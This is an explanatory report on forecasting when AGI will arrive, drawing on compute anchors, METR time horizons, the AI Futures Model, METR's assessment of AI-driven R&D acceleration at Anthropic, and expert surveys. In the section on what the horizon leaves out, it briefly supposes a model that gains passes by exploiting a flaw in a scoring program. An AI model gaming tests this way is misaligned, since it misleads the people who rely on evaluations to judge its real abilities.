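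Many researchers share his doubts about scaling. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question was about a method, not a date, so someone could agree with the majority and still expect AGI by 2035 through a new idea. "Current approaches" is also vague. Reasoning models were a few months old at the time, and respondents may have disagreed about whether further reinforcement learning would count as scaling or as a new approach.

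Cotra's model allows for this possibility only through the 10% weight on requirements beyond all her anchors. If we raise that weight to 25% and reduce the others in proportion, her probability of transformative AI by 2052 falls from 50% to 42%. If we raise it to 50%, the probability falls to 28%. These lower figures apply only if nobody finds a better method by then, so they are too low for someone who expects one within 20 years.

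LeCun's argument is strongest for robots and other physical work, where language models have made less progress than in writing or mathematics. It is weaker against the automation of AI research, which people do mostly with text and code. If current methods can automate that research, the resulting systems could help find the missing design. A forecaster who agrees with LeCun therefore still has to estimate how soon AI will be good enough to help.

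### Multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a very different method and reached one of the lowest estimates. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, they listed ten things they thought must happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
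| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| The cost of running it falls below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electric power grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
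| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%. The target is demanding: by 2043, AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and must be in use at scale. Cotra asked only when somebody could afford to train a transformative model, so the forecasters' views about AI may be closer than their forecasts are.

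Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". If every step has a 90% chance, the product is 35%, and at 80% it is 11%. They thought such a calculation could go wrong by leaving out alternative routes to the same result, or by using unconditional probabilities where each step's probability should be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. They believed they had avoided both mistakes. Their steps do not specify any particular algorithm, and they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today. They also raised their estimates of some dangers, because a country might go to war to stop a rival from getting AGI first.

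The method is valid if every probability is conditional, but people find such probabilities hard to judge because the steps often have a common cause. If five steps are independent and each has a 50% chance, all five happen about 3% of the time. Now suppose each step has a 90% chance if AI is very profitable and a 10% chance if it is not, and that the two cases are equally likely. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but all five now happen about 30% of the time. Cheap chips, good robots, new power plants and weak regulation could all depend on how profitable AI is.

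The risk that war, pandemic or depression derails AGI also depends on when AGI would arrive, since a war in 2040 cannot prevent something that happened in 2033. If AGI might arrive early, the chance of avoiding a derailment before then should be higher than the chance of avoiding one until 2043. The correction is modest, because removing all five derailment steps would still leave the probability of AGI by 2043 at only about 1%.

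The cost step has a much larger effect. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the brain's processing rate to be 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith considered more likely than not to be enough. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s rents for a few dollars an hour, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs less than $25 an hour. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, replacing one worker would take about 250,000 of these chips. Raising the probability of this step from 16% to 80% increases the overall result fivefold, to 2%. If AGI is defined to cover only non-physical work, robots can be left out, and the result rises further to 3.3%.

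Even the corrected figure is well below the 10% to 45% given by the judges of the essay contest the paper was written for. Most of the remaining gap comes from the paper's skepticism about learning speed and chip production, and from treating nearly every obstacle as something that must be overcome separately. The estimate is a useful reminder that affordable training compute alone does not put AI into every workplace, but it is weak evidence that AI able to do most cognitive work won't arrive earlier.

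## Extrapolating AI performance and AI's effect on its own development

Estimates of the compute that AGI requires span more than ten orders of magnitude. Some forecasters avoid this problem by measuring what AI systems can already do and extending the trend. They most often use METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans.

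### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has a collection of tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. It times skilled people on them, then runs each AI model on the same tasks and records how often it succeeds. Models do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how steeply success falls as t increases, and h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model has a one-half probability of success. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h / 4^(1/b). If b is 0.85, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about two. These are hours of human work, and the model may finish the same tasks in minutes.

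The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's horizons for several well-known models, from which we can work out how fast they doubled.

| Model | Release | Horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |

METR's original trend, which began with models from 2019, had a doubling time of about seven months, or growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. Among models released since 2024, the doubling time is closer to three and a half or four months, or growth by a factor of eight to eleven a year.

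Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such a change could be an accident of curve-fitting. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. The faster trend may therefore depend on continued gains from reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning.

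### What the horizon leaves out

METR has few tasks that take people longer than a working day, so a few results can determine a strong model's time horizon. Suppose a model passes five of ten long tasks but gets two of those passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Its success rate is 50% if METR counts those two and 30% if it doesn't. With a slope b of 0.85, shifting the whole curve by that much changes the horizon by a factor of 2.7, which is just under six months of progress at four months per doubling.

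The tasks also have clearer instructions and more definite scoring than most work, and the model doesn't have to coordinate with colleagues or guess what a customer wants. The people METR timed were skilled but often new to the problem. Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times faster. A tenfold correction to the horizon equals 3.3 doublings, or 13 months if each doubling takes four months.

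### Extending the trend to a working year

METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, at 3.1 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so reaching that length takes

log₂(2,000 / 3.1) = 9.3 doublings.

The doublings end in mid-2029 if each takes four months, and in late 2031 if each takes seven. The starting point matters far less than the doubling time. Naam gives the same model's horizon as 4 hours, which would bring the mid-2029 date forward by about six weeks.

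The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in about 25 months, around May 2028. It becomes infinite 40 months from the start, because the shrinking intervals add up to a finite total. Forecasters call such a trend superexponential. An infinite horizon means that the model's success rate no longer falls as tasks get longer. People who can plan and correct their own mistakes may already be close to this.

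### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project combines measured trends with the effect of AI on research. Its model, first published in December 2025, works roughly as follows:

1. Training compute and better algorithms raise the leading company's effective compute.
2. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the company's programming. At some level it becomes an Automated Coder.
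3. Programming by people and AI, together with the chips available for experiments, determines how many experiments the company can run.
4. Research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and interpret them well, determines how much it learns from each. AI's research taste also improves with effective compute.
5. The research produces better algorithms, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. These raise effective compute, and the cycle continues.

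The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder takes. Originally, a forecaster chose the METR time horizon that an Automated Coder would need and how the horizon grows with effective compute, and the model calculated the compute requirement from these. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues described two serious weaknesses of this method: nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether any finite horizon is, and forecasters disagree about how superexponential the trend should be.

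They therefore added two other methods, one based on coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AGI companies) and one based on revenue. For each, the forecaster estimates how the measure grows and what value corresponds to an Automated Coder, which again gives a level of effective compute. Revenue has the advantage that customers pay for results outside a test, but it also depends on prices and on how quickly businesses adopt new tools.

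### Forecasting from coding uplift

Lifland and colleagues prefer the uplift method, which they also present in a simple form. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

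5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months,

which gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The figure of 4 comes from an Anthropic staff survey about Mythos Preview. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that, two months earlier, the company's researchers had given a median of 2 for the previous model. Todd doubted the absolute size of these figures because software engineers in a METR study had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if AI truly accelerated labour fourfold, Anthropic would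 be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely.

The figure of 1.04 is the low end of what METR measured in an experiment. METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. It began a second trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who expected to benefit most from it were probably the most likely to refuse. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and they could not accurately measure the time spent by developers who ran several AI agents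 at once. The second trial therefore probably understates uplift, while staff surveys probably overstate it.

A constant bias in the surveys would distort the level of uplift more than its growth. Lifland and colleagues use this point to defend a short doubling time, since reported uplift, even if exaggerated, rose quickly within a few months. But enthusiasm about a new model could have increased the exaggeration over the same period.

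### How the forecasts moved through August 2026

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder moved earlier in both of the updates that followed the first version of the model.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in programming. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, this lower requirement alone brings the date forward by six months.

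In August, the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because the same forecasters chose the inputs and all three methods largely reflect AI's recent success in programming. Lifland and colleagues also compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario some of them had published in 2025, and judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

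### METR's study of Anthropic

The largest later change came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the report a week later. They had access to test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and records of AI use, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

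The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests on a single scale. The 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 is in the growth of this index. After considering the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

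METR had considered a clear acceleration unlikely because improvements get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. In a rough calculation where training compute grows 5.2-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year. To double that rate without faster growth in training compute, algorithms would have to improve about 47-fold a year. If the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling overall progress therefore takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity.

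METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees said that AI mostly assisted them and did not yet make the most important contributions on its own. The Indian Express reported that in informal polls, those who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If progress only doubled, either these estimates are much too high or other parts of research, such as waiting for experiments, limit how much the extra productivity helps.

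METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further acceleration in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view had changed several times as it received more information.

In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

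### The November forecast

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI explained 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, which makes AI's contribution 2^0.8, or about 1.7. With METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the total acceleration, the contribution would be 1.2, and with 3 it would be 2.4.

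The result surprised them because three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They now used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which AI could replace a company's human researchers.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
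| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research AI can automate | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make the date earlier. The last method includes it, but gives a later date if its runs must also match an effect of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, because the remaining runs show slower growth. Considering all of this, every author expected the milestone to arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

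Selecting runs in this way treats the 1.7-fold effect as known. Suppose instead that a study like METR's would report a doubling 60% of the time when AI's effect is that large, and 15% of the time when it is smaller. Someone who started at 4% should then move to

(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.15) = 14%.

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast much more because they concluded that their model had been wrong. They may be right, but they could not yet tell which part of the model had failed. Their new forecast relies heavily on METR's judgement about a single company.

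### How well the evidence supports a doubling

The estimate of 1.9 depends on choices about the data. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Naam suggests the figure may be lower because much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. METR warned that it might be overstating the change if Anthropic's earlier growth had been unusually slow.

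The shape of the trend is also debatable. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump from a larger model may not happen every year, so this reading suggests slower future progress than a steady doubling would, though it still includes a substantial acceleration. thezvi argues that a jump alone might explain the public models but does not fit the data once unreleased models are included.

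Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute was not the cause, but this does not fully rebut their finding, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Imas and Garicano's analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

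Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The missing evidence matters most for the 80% share METR credited to AI, because researchers can compare public models with the reported test scores but have no comparable way to check what caused the change.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). In the same statement, he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate too, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Naam called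 the secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

Other critics question METR's independence. Mother Jones reports that one of the study's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and that METR depends on the company's cooperation for access. METR takes no payment from AI companies, and its staff held no shares in them at the time, but it acknowledged that some have close social ties to people who work there. These are reasons to want a second study with the same access, but they do not show whether the estimate is too high or too low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR criticised Anthropic's public report for understating the acceleration.

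### Evidence from OpenAI's research

OpenAI has published more data about its own research and reached a more modest conclusion. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claimed that the company had built an automated research intern that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A follow-up in November included a measure like the one METR used at Anthropic. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only about 1.2 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024.

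The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), summarises how OpenAI's agents performed on real research work.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models. Most researchers who had worked on OpenAI's recent models credited the main ideas to people. Yet in a survey of 101 employees, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months to keep the best coding agents.

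Naam considers such data a better guide than METR's tests. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also estimates that forecasts based on capability scores overstate these lengths by factors of 33 and 41. If real-world horizons doubled every four months, a 33-fold error would delay a forecast by about 20 months. But Naam also claims that they grow much more slowly, which would keep widening the gap.

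Whether he is right depends on which success rate we use. If we treat the two groups in the table as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit the kind of curve METR uses to each month, the 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to more than two hours, doubling every five months. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. Still, the figures suggest that agents quickly became able to do longer tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

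How easily somebody can check the work therefore matters for a forecast of automated research. If a program can easily detect failures, a company can run an agent several times and keep the attempt that works, so the 50% horizon is a useful guide. If a person has to inspect every result, the 80% horizon, or an even stricter one, is a better guide to how much human labour AI can replace.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

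AI can speed up research without starting a process that keeps accelerating by itself. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before. If the improved AI supplies twice as much effort per month, the next doubling takes 75% as long, so a 12-month doubling would be followed by one of 9 months and then one of just under 7. If the improved AI supplies only 1.2 times as much effort per month, the next doubling takes 25% longer, and progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

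In July 2026, METR introduced a paper on this question, with a commentary by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham. In September, Cunningham and colleagues published work concluding that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. METR's Anthropic study is consistent with this, because a company can progress twice as fast when AI helps its researchers and still need growing budgets to maintain that pace.

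The distinction affects how far ahead the November forecast can be extended. A straight-line projection to the Superhuman AI Researcher depends only on the recent pace continuing for another year or so. Forecasts of much faster progress after that point depend on each improvement in AI providing more than enough research effort to produce the next. Even if AI researchers were plentiful, the need for experiments could prevent this, because experiments take time and use chips, and the company cannot add chips at will.

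### What a slowdown would change

The August forecasts assumed the fastest feasible development, while the November forecasts assumed only that there would be no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the two sets of dates are not perfectly comparable. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

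A slowdown delays AI milestones more if it starts early. Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in September 2027 without a slowdown. If companies halve the pace of progress from January 2027, the remaining eight months of work take sixteen, and the date moves to May 2028. If they wait until July, it moves only to November 2027. This calculation leaves out AI's contribution to research. Including it would make the difference larger if an early slowdown also delayed the AI systems that speed up later work.

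## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and their record

A forecaster can estimate when AGI will arrive by reasoning from how long researchers have tried without success, or by asking many people for a date and combining their answers. Neither method requires an estimate of compute or a trend in test scores.

### Learning from years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, considered what someone should believe about AGI timelines if they knew little more than when AI research began, how much effort it had received and that AGI did not yet exist. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In the version Epoch AI illustrates, each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The trials start in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field.

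The forecaster begins with a guess f for the chance of success in the first year and lowers it after every failure. In the simplest case, the estimated chance for the next year after n failures is

1 / (1/f + n).

Setting f to 1/300 amounts to starting as if one success had already occurred in 300 attempts. Researchers had failed for 65 years by 2021, so the estimate was 1/365, or 0.27% a year. The chance of at least one success in the next m years is

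m / (1/f − 1 + n + m),

which for 2022 to 2036 gives 15 / (299 + 65 + 15), or 4%.

The answer depends heavily on f, because 65 failures are few compared with 300. It rises to 8% if f is 1/100 and falls to 1.4% if f is 1/1,000. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for such problems, sets f to 1/2 and gives 19%, but it also implies that the founders of AI had an even chance of success in their first year. Davidson chose f by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals of scientific fields.

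Counting years ignores the field's growth, so Davidson also tried counting researcher-years and computation. If the number of researchers grows by 10% a year, the next 15 years will contain about three times as much work as the field's whole history, even though that history spans more than four times as many years. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%, and other plausible inputs gave 1% to 18%. For 2100, his *Report on semi-informative priors* gives 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

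It is hard to say what the first trial was, and harder to say how likely it was to succeed. Davidson also deliberately leaves out evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. Five more years without AGI lower the yearly estimate only from 1/365 to 1/370, whether AI systems made no progress or, as happened, became able to write most of a company's software. Davidson's result is therefore best used as a starting point that a forecaster adjusts for the progress AI has made.

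### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will match people, assuming that science continues without major disruption. The combined answers give a 50% chance that this will happen by the dates below.

| Answers from | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | All occupations fully automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
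| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper by Katja Grace and colleagues on the 2023 survey, also gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and of all occupations becoming automatable by 2037. AI Impacts did not publish the results from December 2024 until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied.

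Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. The survey's median date is the year when the average reaches 50%, which is not a date that a typical researcher gave. The averaging matters most when people disagree widely. Suppose half the respondents are sure that HLMI will arrive before 2035 and the other half are sure it will arrive after 2100. The average then stays at 50% for 65 years, and a few extra replies from either side could move the median by decades.

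Older surveys gave dates in the same range. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, describe a survey of 21 attendees at a 2009 AGI conference, whose median estimate for superhuman AGI was 2045. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a larger survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. But Müller and Bostrom defined the term as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply.

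A small survey from October 2026 gives far earlier dates. Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. According to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, so the median answer was three to five years. But 52% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% must have expected such a breakthrough within five years.

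### Panels, forecasting sites and company leaders

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, including superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

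People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century and half of that probability falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The date for an overall 50% chance must be later. (This combines the medians of two separate answers, so it is only approximate.)

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has two well-known questions about AGI. In July 2026 its forecasters gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker target requires one system to pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of language understanding, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. The stronger target adds harder versions of such tests and a robot that can assemble a model car. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for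 thresholds of this kind had fallen from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, even when the thresholds included robotics.

Fixed criteria make a question easier to resolve, but they may not match what people care about. For example, a company has little reason to prove that its best model can play a video game from 1984, so the weaker system could exist for some time before anyone demonstrates it. Forecasters have to allow for that delay.

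The heads of AI companies give the earliest dates. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that some expected AGI within one to four years. Hassabis's date of 2028 or 2029 is in that range. Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind with him, gave a 50% chance by 2028 in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Legg had been giving about the same date for more than a decade, so his forecast, at least, cannot be a reaction to the success of ChatGPT.

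### Why the dates differ

Different definitions explain part of the spread. Cybernews required AI to match a well-trained person across a wide range of tasks, while AI Impacts required it to outperform people at every task, including physical work, at a lower cost. But definitions do not explain why the institute's experts gave a later date than the AI Impacts respondents. The institute's target excludes occupations that are mainly physical, and its experts answered more than a year later, when AI was much better. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

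The gap between the dates for tasks and for occupations was still 56 years in the 2024 survey, although machines that can do every task should be able to take over every occupation. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves. Those asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and tried to name one of the last that machines would take over. Thinking about the hardest case probably made full automation seem more distant, but AI Impacts says it does not know why the gap is so large.

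The form of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some respondents for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. In the 2016 survey, the second form produced consistently later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts the dates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. A five-year difference between two surveys with different wording is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in opinion.

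The results also depend on who answers. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* objected that only 15% of those invited had replied in 2023, and that researchers who do not worry about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts had looked for such a bias and found none in the replies to individual questions, but it cannot know what the other 85% believe. A bias in the opposite direction is also likely, because researchers at the leading companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. The people who work with the most advanced systems are therefore probably underrepresented.

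*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. It found that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Both groups could be right about their own work, because they have different jobs and AI is already better at programming than at nursing or plumbing. Everitt and colleagues report that forecasts also differed by region in the first AI Impacts survey, with researchers in Asia giving dates more than 30 years earlier than those in North America.

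Incentives probably explain part of the difference between company and outside forecasts. Company leaders raise money and recruit staff on the promise of AGI, so predicting an early date helps their business. They also see unreleased models and internal results that outsiders cannot see. Forecasting sites and panels reward accuracy, but only when a question resolves, and someone who predicts 2050 may wait decades to learn whether they were right.

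Finally, survey answers go out of date. Respondents gave the 2042 figure when reasoning models had only just appeared, and it was nearly two years old when AI Impacts published it. Between October 2023 and December 2024, the median moved five years earlier. If it kept moving at that rate, it would have reached about 2034 by November 2026. But it had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, so its pace is too uneven for this extrapolation to replace a new survey.

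### Dates that have passed

Many earlier forecasts of human-level AI have failed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. The same year, the mathematician I. J. Good thought an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not exist before the end of the century. *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said it had misquoted him. Moravec's date of about 2010 has also passed.

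In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. More than a third of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years away when the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and predictions current in 2012 were much like earlier ones that had already failed. These similarities are a good reason not to trust a date just because an expert gave it.

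AGI, by most definitions, does not exist yet, so every predicted date that has passed was too early. A 1970 prediction that AGI would arrive in 2100 cannot yet be judged. Even if most forecasters expected AGI far too late, a list of expired dates would include only the early predictions. The old record therefore shows that leading researchers can be wrong by decades, but not that forecasters in general expect AGI too soon.

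### Scoring recent forecasts

Forecasts of test scores are a fairer check on forecasters because they can be wrong in either direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in the field expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute has since concluded from benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

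*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by several groups, including Todd's own, with what had happened by October 2026.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
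| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

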